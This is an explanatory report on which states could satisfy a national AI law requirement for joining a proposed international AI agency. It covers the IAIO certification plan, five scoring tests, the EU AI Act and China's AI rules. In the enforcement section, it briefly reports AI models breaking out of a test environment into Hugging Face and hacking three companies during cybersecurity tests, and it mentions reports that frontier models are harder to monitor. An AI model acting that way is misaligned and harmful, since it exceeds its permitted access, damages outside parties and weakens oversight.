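# Which states could meet a national AI law requirement for joining an international AI agency

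## What a national AI law requirement would ask of a state

An international AI agency is a proposed body, founded by states, that would set common rules for the most capable AI systems and check whether countries follow them. Its advocates usually compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, or the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets safety standards for flying. In July 2025 China formally proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, becoming the first major power to propose an AI institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway led a call to strengthen controls on frontier AI and explore a new international institution. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts 21 countries and the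 European Commission as supporters of what appears to be the same text, while *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) puts the number at more than 30 countries, most of them European.

Some proposals for an international AI agency include a national AI law requirement, under which a state must have specified AI legislation before it can join the agency or be certified by it. Which states could meet the requirement depends heavily on what counts as an AI law. A short act of principles and a licensing system with fines are both AI legislation, and an agency could accept either or insist on the second. The five tests below, drawn from published proposals, separate these possibilities and can be applied to the laws in force on 6 December 2026. No existing agency is known to use these tests.

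### Before joining and after joining

Accession is the formal act by which a state joins a treaty or an organisation. If the requirement is a condition for joining, the state changes its law first, somebody checks the result, and accession or certification follows. If it is a duty that begins after joining, the state signs, becomes a member, and then has to change its law to comply, often with outside auditors checking its progress.

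In aviation, a state can belong to ICAO despite gaps in its regulation, but those gaps can shut its airlines out of a foreign market. ICAO audits states that are already members and can organise help when it finds a serious weakness. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff on site, and France, the United Kingdom and Singapore hosted donated courses. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs its own assessment of whether foreign governments meet ICAO standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its government does not. The most detailed plan for an AI agency adopts this arrangement.

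### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, an international body approves a state's regulatory system rather than companies or products. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes.

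Leading AI countries will not want international staff inside their companies learning how the best models work, though less advanced states may hope for that. Trager and colleagues therefore have the IAIO certify states. Each country's own regulator inspects companies, and the IAIO checks the regulator. This arrangement protects trade secrets, but it also makes the scheme depend on national law, because the IAIO would have nothing to certify in a country without AI rules.

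States with advanced AI industries would first regulate them at home, share what they learn, and encourage other countries to set up similar regulators. A group of aligned states would then found the IAIO, which would work with those regulators on standards for data centres, AI companies and the regulatory systems themselves. The IAIO would judge each state on whether it has put the international standards into statute and whether it can enforce its regulations reliably. Trager and colleagues expect the check on enforcement to look at results. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that polices money-laundering rules, which rates countries against 11 "immediate outcomes" and places the weak ones on a grey or black list.

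Certification would affect a state's access to trade in AI. Participating states would refuse to import AI products whose supply chains run through uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialised chips, models and other AI inputs to those countries. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, describes two versions of the plan. In the "basic" version, each government decides for itself whether to adopt these restrictions. In the "strong" version, a country must write them into domestic law before the IAIO can certify it.

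The argument for the strong version is that it would reduce free riding. Punishing a rule-breaker normally harms the punisher too, so each government hopes that another will do it, and often nobody does. If every certified state already has the import and export bans in its law, punishment happens by default, and governments would have to act together to stop it. Trager and colleagues also cite work by Steven Hoffman and others, who found in 2022 that treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims. They acknowledge that founding members would need more political will to sign up, and that if one very large market left, others might follow until only the basic version, or nothing, remained.

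A small country without the staff to monitor AI companies could ask the IAIO to do it. The country would still have to impose legal penalties itself, and it would count as fully compliant only if it reliably used the IAIO's findings in its own enforcement.

### What the standards would contain

The proposed standards, like most recent AI law, depend on a few technical terms. A general-purpose AI model, such as the model behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of tasks, and companies build other products on it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. Trager and colleagues instead define a frontier model as one with capabilities sufficient to pose risks to public safety.

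Capability and danger are hard to measure before a model exists, so lawmakers often use a training compute threshold instead. This is an amount of computation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer), above which extra legal duties apply. Trager and colleagues give 10^24 FLOP as an example. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts the frontier at 10^26, a hundred times higher. That gap is a reason to be cautious about any fixed number. As algorithms improve, developers get the same capability from less computation, and Trager and colleagues accept that regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold.

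With these terms in hand, the list of "IAIO Jurisdictional Standards" is short. The organisation could require each country to run a licensing system with three kinds of licence:

- A licence for developing and deploying a frontier model above the compute threshold. Before building the system, the company tells its national regulator how it will train the model, on what data and on which hardware. The company or a third party evaluates the risks. The regulator must be technically able to check that the project really ran on the hardware named, and it controls access to the finished model, including security measures against copying and against harmful modification.
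- A licence for any AI company that trains models with more than a certain amount of compute. To get it, the company has to show that its systems are secure, that it follows guidance on sharing models, and that it has complied with the rules in the past.
- A licence for data centres, and their operators, above a certain size, for example 1,000 data-centre-quality chips. Operators may not rent computing power to unlicensed companies or projects. They account for the chips they buy, protect frontier models against attack, and report customers who train such models or use them for high-risk purposes. Breaches bring penalties and possibly the loss of the licence.

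The example figures fit together, because the smallest data centre that needs a licence could train a model at the threshold of 10^24 operations in about a month. Suppose each of its thousand chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a reasonable rate for a leading chip of 2023. Together they perform 4 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the threshold after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. They would need nearly eight years to reach 10^26.

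Besides the licences, Trager and colleagues want national legislators to create liability for harm, because existing law in the United States, their main example, makes it hard for victims even to bring a case. These are one possible set of standards. They say the IAIO "could" require licences, and they would let each government choose the precise legal mechanism, so a state that reached the same result without licences might still qualify.

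### Proposals that put less weight on prior law

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. The closest to the IAIO is the Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help states apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. The lightest monitoring would be self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter form would check whether countries adopt good rules, and sometimes whether they enforce them, as ICAO and FATF do. The strictest would send inspectors to large data centres. States would find it harder to agree on more intrusive monitoring.

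Ho and colleagues would use incentives to attract states to this organisation, and their description contains no rule that a state must legislate before it joins. Members might get access to advanced AI or to computing resources, and states might restrict AI imports from countries that the organisation has not certified. The import restrictions would still require certification, and with it some standard for national law. This similarity to the IAIO plan is not independent support for it, because Trager, Carnegie and Ho co-wrote both papers.

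Ho and colleagues also raise two difficulties that apply to any law requirement. First, a small club of like-minded states decides faster but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Second, the technology changes quickly. In 2023 they reported that the compute cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years, so frontier models soon became both outdated and widely available. A law that satisfied the agency at certification could fail to cover the right models a few years later.

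A conventional treaty would impose duties on states after they join. Martin and Kelly (2025), two American law professors, argue for such a treaty in *The Global Risk in Trump's AI Action Plan*. Under their proposal, states would not need to meet a national law requirement before joining. The binding convention would cover only frontier AI and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across the board. It would govern the conditions under which developers build these systems and impose reporting and verification duties. States might begin with a framework convention and add a protocol with firmer obligations later, as they did with climate change, or the leading AI states might start alone, following the precedent of the Partial Test Ban Treaty on nuclear weapons.

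Two other texts suggest what national law might have to cover. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* pairs domestic rules for frontier developers, such as risk assessments and prior approval, with an international agency that harmonises and monitors those rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers face audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development. That power needs a legal basis in each country, whether the law is passed before or after the treaty.

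### Five tests

The statute test is the simplest. A state passes if it has a law specifically about AI that was adopted by its legislature or is directly binding on it as European Union law, such as the EU AI Act. The test is based on the "statutory adoption" requirement in Trager and colleagues. It is looser than that requirement because an AI law with any content will do, whereas the IAIO would look for its own standards in the text. It is also stricter in one respect, because a government could satisfy the IAIO by writing the three licences into an existing act on telecommunications or product safety, but would still fail the statute test. The word "specifically" does not come from any clause. It is an interpretation based on what people ordinarily mean when they ask whether a country has an AI law.

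To pass the binding-duty test, a state's rules must impose duties on private companies that develop or supply AI, with penalties for breach. The rules can take any legal form, so a ministry's order backed by fines counts, but an act of parliament that only encourages companies does not. The penalty requirement comes directly from the IAIO plan, which includes penalties for data centres and calls for "new statutes or rules" that punish irresponsible development and release. Accepting any legal form is again an interpretation, but a fairly safe one, because Trager and colleagues leave governments free to choose the mechanism.

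To pass the developer test, a country must legally require the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to assess risk, test the model or report serious incidents. Risk evaluation is part of the frontier-model licence, while testing before release and incident reporting appear in the September 2026 call, as Komaitis describes it. Any one of the three duties is enough, which is generous because the IAIO plan would require developers to get a licence before starting work. The test sets no compute threshold of its own because the published figures differ a hundredfold, and it would be arbitrary to fail a country for choosing one over the other.

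The authority test requires a named public body that is operating and has legal power to demand information from AI companies and order changes. This follows from the IAIO's check on capacity to enforce, and from the frontier-model licence, under which companies submit information and regulators mandate security measures. Capacity also depends on competence, which would take an inspection to assess because the law shows only a regulator's powers. Komaitis warns that too few institutions can independently understand and test frontier AI, and that governments risk relying for evidence on the companies they are trying to regulate. A regulator with broad powers but very few staff would pass the authority test but might well fail a FATF-style review of results.

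A state passes the trade test if its law restricts AI imports from states that lack the agency's approval, or exports of AI chips and models to them. This test has the clearest source, but the case that it is necessary is the weakest, because Trager and colleagues offer it as an optional condition of certification and it belongs only to the version that Harack calls strong. No agency is known to grant such approval yet, so a legislature has no approval to refer to in its law. Several countries control exports of AI chips, and Ho and colleagues mention American, Japanese and Dutch restrictions on sales to China. But those controls do not depend on whether an international body has approved the buyer's regulatory system, so on a strict reading they do not meet the test.

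### Scoring, and an invented state

Every state is scored the same way on each of the five tests. A state passes if it has the required rule in force and the rule applies now. It gets a partial if it has adopted the rule but the rule does not yet apply, or if the rule covers only part of the country or subject, as in a federation where only two provinces regulate AI. A state fails if it has only a bill, a strategy or a voluntary guideline, or nothing at all. Because the scoring is consistent, it is possible to count how many states pass each test. Combining one state's five results into a grade would make less sense, because no proposal treats the five matters as equally important.

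Take an invented country, Arvenia. Its parliament has passed an AI act, now in force, under which companies "shall endeavour" to develop AI safely, but the act contains no penalties. It also creates an AI council, which meets monthly and can advise ministers and companies but cannot compel anyone. Suppose parliament then amends the act. From January 2028, AI suppliers will face fines for breaking safety duties, and developers of frontier models will have to assess risks. The council immediately gets the power to demand documents, but not to order changes.

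| Test | Arvenia today | Arvenia after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Pass | Pass |
| Binding duty | Fail: no penalties | Partial: adopted, applies from 2028 |
| Developer | Fail: encouragement only | Partial: adopted, applies from 2028 |
| Authority | Fail: the council only advises | Partial: can demand documents, cannot order changes |
| Trade | Fail | Fail |

An agency that required only "national AI legislation" would admit Arvenia today. The IAIO would reject it because Arvenia cannot enforce anything. Under the strong version, the IAIO would reject it even after 2028 because Arvenia would lack trade restrictions. A convention like the one Martin and Kelly sketch would let Arvenia sign first and legislate later.

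A state can also fail the statute test and still pass the binding-duty and authority tests. Arvenia's neighbour, Lusmark, has no AI act, but its technology ministry has issued binding orders under older laws, with fines, and a regulator there can demand a company's records and make it change or withdraw a model. An agency whose rules required only an AI statute would admit Arvenia and exclude Lusmark, although of the two only Lusmark can compel AI companies to act.

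## The European Union's AI Act and its 27 member states

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and could qualify all 27 member states at once because it is a regulation. An EU regulation binds companies and governments in every member state directly, whereas a directive sets a goal that each national parliament must write its own law to reach. A court in Lisbon or Riga applies the AI Act as it would apply a national statute, and the Act prevails over any national law that conflicts with it. Every member state therefore has an AI law in force, even if its own parliament has never voted on AI.

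An agency that accepted only acts of national parliaments would exclude countries with some of the strictest AI rules in the world, for a reason unrelated to what those rules require. The statute test avoids this by counting EU law that binds a state directly.

### Four sets of rules and a new timetable

The Act places its strictest rules on the AI its drafters considered most dangerous. It bans some uses, regulates "high-risk" systems closely, and requires disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models.

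The EU changed the timetable through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change was made because late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The dates below come from the official text in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a widely used guide to the Act.

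| Rules | Highest fine | Apply from | Changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 February 2025 | Two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | 2 December 2027 (stand-alone); 2 August 2028 (in regulated products) | Postponed from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2026 | Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
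| General-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | No postponement |

For large companies the ceiling is whichever figure is higher.

The original bans include social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. The Omnibus added bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A supplier breaks the new bans if it built the system to produce such material, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The bans can therefore apply to an ordinary image generator as well as a "nudification" app.

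The EU has retreated furthest on high-risk systems. Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Suppliers will have to manage risks throughout a system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and show before sale that the system complies. These requirements don't apply yet. The EU has delayed them by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for those in products.

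Even after the delay ends, the high-risk rules will apply to systems put on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly after that date or if public authorities use them. Systems used by public authorities will have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design may never have to meet the rules for that tool.

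The Omnibus also moved two smaller deadlines. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can test new AI, and the Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale.

Most of the transparency rules took effect on schedule. Since August, chatbot suppliers have had to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake has had to label it. Suppliers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than 180 organisations signed a voluntary code on how to do this. Foreign companies that supply the European market must also comply.

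### General-purpose models

The developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model safely, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, when a model crosses this threshold, but may argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and can change the threshold without new legislation. The threshold is ten times the example in the IAIO plan and a tenth of the highest proposal described earlier.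 The thousand-chip data centre in the IAIO example would need about 290 days to reach it.

Above the threshold, a developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The systemic risks include "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offense", according to a Commission statement quoted by Fortune (2026). The developer test requires only one of three duties, and the Act imposes all three. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found no binding duty outside the EU for model developers to evaluate their models, in a sample that excluded the United States and China.

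The IAIO's founders might still find the Act too weak. European developers do not need a licence to train a frontier model or approval to release one, and data centres do not need an AI licence. If the IAIO insisted on its three licences, all 27 member states would have to wait for the EU to amend the Act.

Developers have had to meet these duties for new models since August 2025. They have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market by then, but this later deadline applies to few of today's most capable systems.

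### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU. Under the Act, only the Commission, not national regulators, can fine a developer for breaking the rules on these models. It could not issue fines for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model and obtain access to it, order changes, and fine the developer. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

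The Omnibus extended the office's authority from models to some finished products. With exceptions, the office alone now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, its officials can enter company premises, copy and seal records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, seems to qualify on both grounds. OpenAI builds it on its own models, and in August the Commission designated it a very large search engine, according to Buza and Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

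The first cases came before the Act's enforcement powers took effect. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from a test environment. Days later Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. EU officials said both companies had informed the Commission before going public, Euronext reported. But according to 高, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. These accounts are hard to reconcile, which is awkward because the law relies on developers to report their own accidents.

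*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, its first regulatory move under the Act. By November it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report by the news site Rapporteur, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

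Enforcement seems to have been limited to asking questions. In November three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Buza and Taha (2026) note in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that in October the Commission was still consulting on the procedural rules for enforcement.

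Staffing may explain some of the caution. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The AI Office still does well on the authority test, which counts only legal powers.

### Which states have appointed their regulators

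National regulators supervise the hiring tools, medical devices and chatbots that fall outside the AI Office's remit. Every member state had to designate two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A notifying authority approves the bodies that certify AI products. A market surveillance authority polices the products themselves, and only this one counts for the authority test. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists its powers, which include accessing documents, data sets and source code, ordering corrective action and imposing penalties.

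Most governments missed the deadline. In March 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list. The Future of Life Institute published a fuller count on 17 June, ten months after the deadline:

- Nine states had designated both authorities: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
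- Twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one authority: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden.
- Six had designated neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Size and wealth did not help, since Germany and France were both late while Malta and Cyprus were ready. Some of the late states were close. Poland's lower house had passed its bill six days before the count, and the German bill had cabinet approval but still had to go through both chambers of parliament. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023, but an April version of the Commission's list still marked its designation as awaiting final adoption. The number of states with working regulators has probably risen since June.

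Denmark may have to move the other way. The Future of Life Institute cites a Danish law, in force since August 2025, that names the Agency for Digital Government and two other bodies as supervisors. But *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), published in the Danish newspaper B.T. on 6 August, reported that Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor and that citizens had no way to file complaints. Both could be right if the 2025 law covered only the rules that applied at the time, such as the bans, and not the transparency rules that began a year later.

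Designation is also weak evidence that anyone is doing the work. The Act requires national authorities to have enough money, staff and technical expertise, but neither the institute's table nor the Commission's list shows how many people they employ. The Commission can open an infringement procedure against governments that miss the deadline, and the case may end in the EU's Court of Justice. Most treaty bodies have no such way to compel a member to build the regulator it promised.

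### What Italy's own law adds

Italy was the first member state to pass a national law implementing the Act. Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, makes the National Cybersecurity Agency the market surveillance authority and the Agency for Digital Italy the notifying authority. Parliament left much of the detail to the government, which issued a legislative decree on the authorities in October 2026.

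The law also covers areas that the AI Act leaves to member states. It makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to spread harmful deepfakes without the victim's consent, and it requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI. Lawyers and other professionals must tell clients when they use AI. The law expressly adds no obligations beyond those in the AI Act for companies that develop AI systems and general-purpose models.

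The Act exists to give companies one set of rules across the single market, so Italy, like any member state, has little room to impose stricter ones on the same products. Other countries seem to be following the Italian pattern. Schrepel (2026), in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. National legislation designates the enforcer and adds some criminal and family law. To learn how Italy regulates frontier developers, an agency would still have to read the EU text.

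### Could a member state join by itself?

A member state could correctly claim that the AI Act gives it an AI law, but EU membership restricts its freedom to sign the agency's treaty.

Under Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU can conclude an international agreement that "may affect common rules or alter their scope". This principle dates from a 1971 Court of Justice judgment on road transport, which held that once the EU has common rules on a subject, member states may not make outside commitments that could undermine them. A treaty setting rules for how frontier developers assess risk or report incidents would regulate the same matters as the AI Act, so the EU would very likely have to join on behalf of its member states or alongside them.

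The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a precedent, because the EU itself signed it in September 2024 and its member states did not sign individually.

The case for separate membership rests on two exceptions. The first is national security, which remains the responsibility of each state. The AI Act does not cover military, defence or national security uses. This exception would support separate membership in a treaty on military AI, but the IAIO plan covers only civilian AI. The second applies when the EU rules and the treaty both set only minimum standards. In a 1993 opinion on a labour convention, the Court accepted that states can then meet the stricter of the two without undermining EU law. The AI Act, however, mostly sets uniform rules, so this argument looks weak for frontier models.

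The agency's own charter could also keep the EU from joining, because many international organisations, including ICAO and the IAEA, admit only states. Where the EU cannot become a member, its member states can join with its authorisation and act together on its behalf. The Food and Agriculture Organization instead changed its constitution, which let the EU join in 1991 alongside its member states. For each agenda item, either the EU votes or its member states do. An AI agency that wanted the EU as a member would be wise to include a similar clause from the start.

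Certification could be simpler under the IAIO plan because inspectors could assess the AI Office once and apply the result to all 27 states, at least for frontier models. But then no member state would control its own qualification. Estonia, for example, cannot strengthen the AI Act by itself if the agency raises its standards, and when the EU postpones a set of rules, as it did in July, all 27 states fall behind at once.

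### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

These three countries belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them. EU regulations bind them only after a committee of EU and EEA representatives adds each act to the EEA Agreement, as the Norwegian Government's *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* explains. In April 2026, 595 EU acts were waiting to be added, according to the EEA Joint Committee (2026).

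The AI Act was one of them. In mid-June the Future of Life Institute still listed it as not yet applicable in Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, although all three attend meetings of the EU's AI Board as observers. Norway had gone furthest: it had chosen its communications authority as coordinating supervisor and expected its own implementing law to take effect in the summer. Norwegian companies that sell AI in the EU must follow the Act, like any foreign supplier, but that does not give Norway an AI law.

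Unless the Norwegian law or a committee decision has taken effect since June, all three countries fail the statute test. Norway would then be outside an agency that requires a national AI law, even though its prime minister helped lead the September call for a new institution.

### How the 27 score

| Test | Pass | Partial | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Binding duty | 27 | 0 | 0 |
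| Developer | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority | 8 | 19 | 0 |
| Trade | 0 | 0 | 27 |

The binding-duty score could be challenged, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet and, in a state without a regulator, there may be nobody who can punish a small chatbot company for breaking the transparency rules. All 27 states still pass, because the duties on general-purpose models apply in every one of them and the Commission does not need a national government's help to fine companies that breach those duties.

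Every member state gets at least a partial pass on the authority test because the AI Office is operating and has the necessary powers, though it covers only part of the subject. Eight states pass fully because they also had their own market surveillance authority in the June count. That figure excludes Denmark because of doubt about its designation. An agency concerned only with frontier models could reasonably ignore national regulators and pass all 27 states.

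No member state passes the trade test. The Commission can keep a model off the European market if its developer breaks the rules, but not because the developer's home country lacks an international agency's approval. A member state could not easily fix this alone, because the EU controls trade policy and would have to impose any ban on AI imports from uncertified countries. Member states have somewhat more freedom over exports, because national governments issue the licences and can add their own controls on security grounds, as the Netherlands has done for chip-making machines.

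## China's targeted AI rules

China has no national AI act, but since 2023 companies have needed government clearance to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, and officials can order them to shut the service down. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls the Chinese approach "targeted rules", in which each set of rules covers one kind of service or one problem. China closely resembles Lusmark, the invented country that regulates AI through binding ministerial orders.

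### Laws, regulations and measures

Chinese legislation comes in tiers. The National People's Congress (the legislature) and its Standing Committee pass laws. The State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations, which rank below laws. Ministries and agencies issue departmental rules, which rank lower still and usually have "measures" or "provisions" in the title. Agencies also publish notices and opinions, which lawyers call normative documents. Provincial and city congresses can pass local regulations for their own territory.

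Between 2021 and 2025 the State Council sent 60 bills to the Standing Committee and made or revised 165 administrative regulations, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. None of them was a general law or regulation on AI. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) for the law firm Han Kun, classes China's AI rules as departmental rules and normative documents under three national laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, leads on most of the AI rules and usually signs them jointly with other departments.

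The low rank limits the rules' force. Under China's Legislation Law, a ministry may add to companies' duties only if a law or a State Council measure gives it a basis. A 2021 State Council notice caps fines in departmental rules at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a breach harms people's life, health or financial security, unless the State Council approves more. When a company challenges a regulator in court, judges must apply laws and administrative regulations but only "refer to" departmental rules, so they can decline to follow a rule that conflicts with higher law.

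### The 2023 measures on generative AI

Seven departments issued the most important set, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), the measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. This includes foreign suppliers and companies that offer a model through a programming interface, which lets other software use it. The CAC can have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

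Companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from older internet rules, and the CAC reads it broadly enough to include almost any public chatbot. In practice, the filing requires the provider to test its model against a technical standard, submit the results to the CAC's provincial office, and wait for approval before launching. An app that only calls an approved model needs a lighter registration.

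This is closer to a licence than anything in the EU AI Act, but the assessment covers different dangers from those in the IAIO plan. The national cybersecurity standards committee's 2024 standard lists 31 risks, most of them about the content of a model's answers, such as political subversion, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. A model could pass without anyone checking whether it can help design a pathogen.

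The duties that continue after launch also focus on content. Providers must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prevent output that Chinese law bans, including incitement to subvert the state, separatism, obscenity and false information. They must use lawfully sourced data and models, respect intellectual property, take steps against discrimination, and keep minors from becoming dependent on the service. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model through further training or similar means, and report to the authorities. During an inspection, it must explain its training data, how workers labelled the data, and how the algorithm works.

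The measures set no fines of their own, so officials first apply the penalties in the national laws. The highest, for serious misuse of personal information, is 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. If those laws provide no penalty for the breach, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

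### Labels, companions and agents

Labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must attach visible or audible labels to AI-generated content and hide further information in the file, and online platforms must check for these marks. The measures are legally only a normative document, but they bind companies in practice because they spell out a labelling duty from a 2023 departmental rule on "deep synthesis" (deepfakes and other synthetic media), and officials punish breaches under that rule and others.

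The rules on human-like services, which the CAC and four other departments issued on 10 April 2026, have been in force since 15 July. They cover AI that imitates a person's character and offers continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. They don't cover customer service bots, work assistants or study tools unless these also provide such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the main duties. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems about to commit suicide.

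These rules also set out more procedure than the 2023 measures do. A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch, after a major technical change, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Provincial offices must review the assessments every year and may inspect a company on site if it has not done one properly, according to the full text in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). App stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. Where no higher law sets a penalty, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for refusing to correct a breach or for serious cases, and from 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if a breach harms someone's life or health. Both maximums are the highest the State Council allows regulators of this rank to set, and the larger is about $30,000.

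The May 2026 opinions on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, do not bind companies in this way. Opinions of this kind set policy for officials and industry, and a company faces no penalty merely for departing from them. Qiao and colleagues list the opinions beside the three sets of rules on generative AI, labelling and human-like services, which might suggest that all four have the same force. techieray (2026), in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, more accurately calls the opinions "implementation guidelines".

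| Rules | Legal form | In force since | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services | Departmental rule | August 2023 | Yes |
| Labelling of AI content | Normative document | September 2025 | Yes, with penalties from other rules |
| Human-like services | Departmental rule | July 2026 | Yes |
| AI agents | Policy opinions | Issued May 2026 | No |

### Enforcement

The CAC reported that 302 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year. Another 105 apps built on approved models had registered with local offices. The totals have grown since, but these figures show that the filing system was working at scale within 18 months.

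The regulator also removes products. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it reported that in the first phase it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs and agents. It had also removed about 960,000 pieces of illegal content and acted against 3,700 accounts. The targets included tools for undressing people in photographs and services that had skipped the filing.

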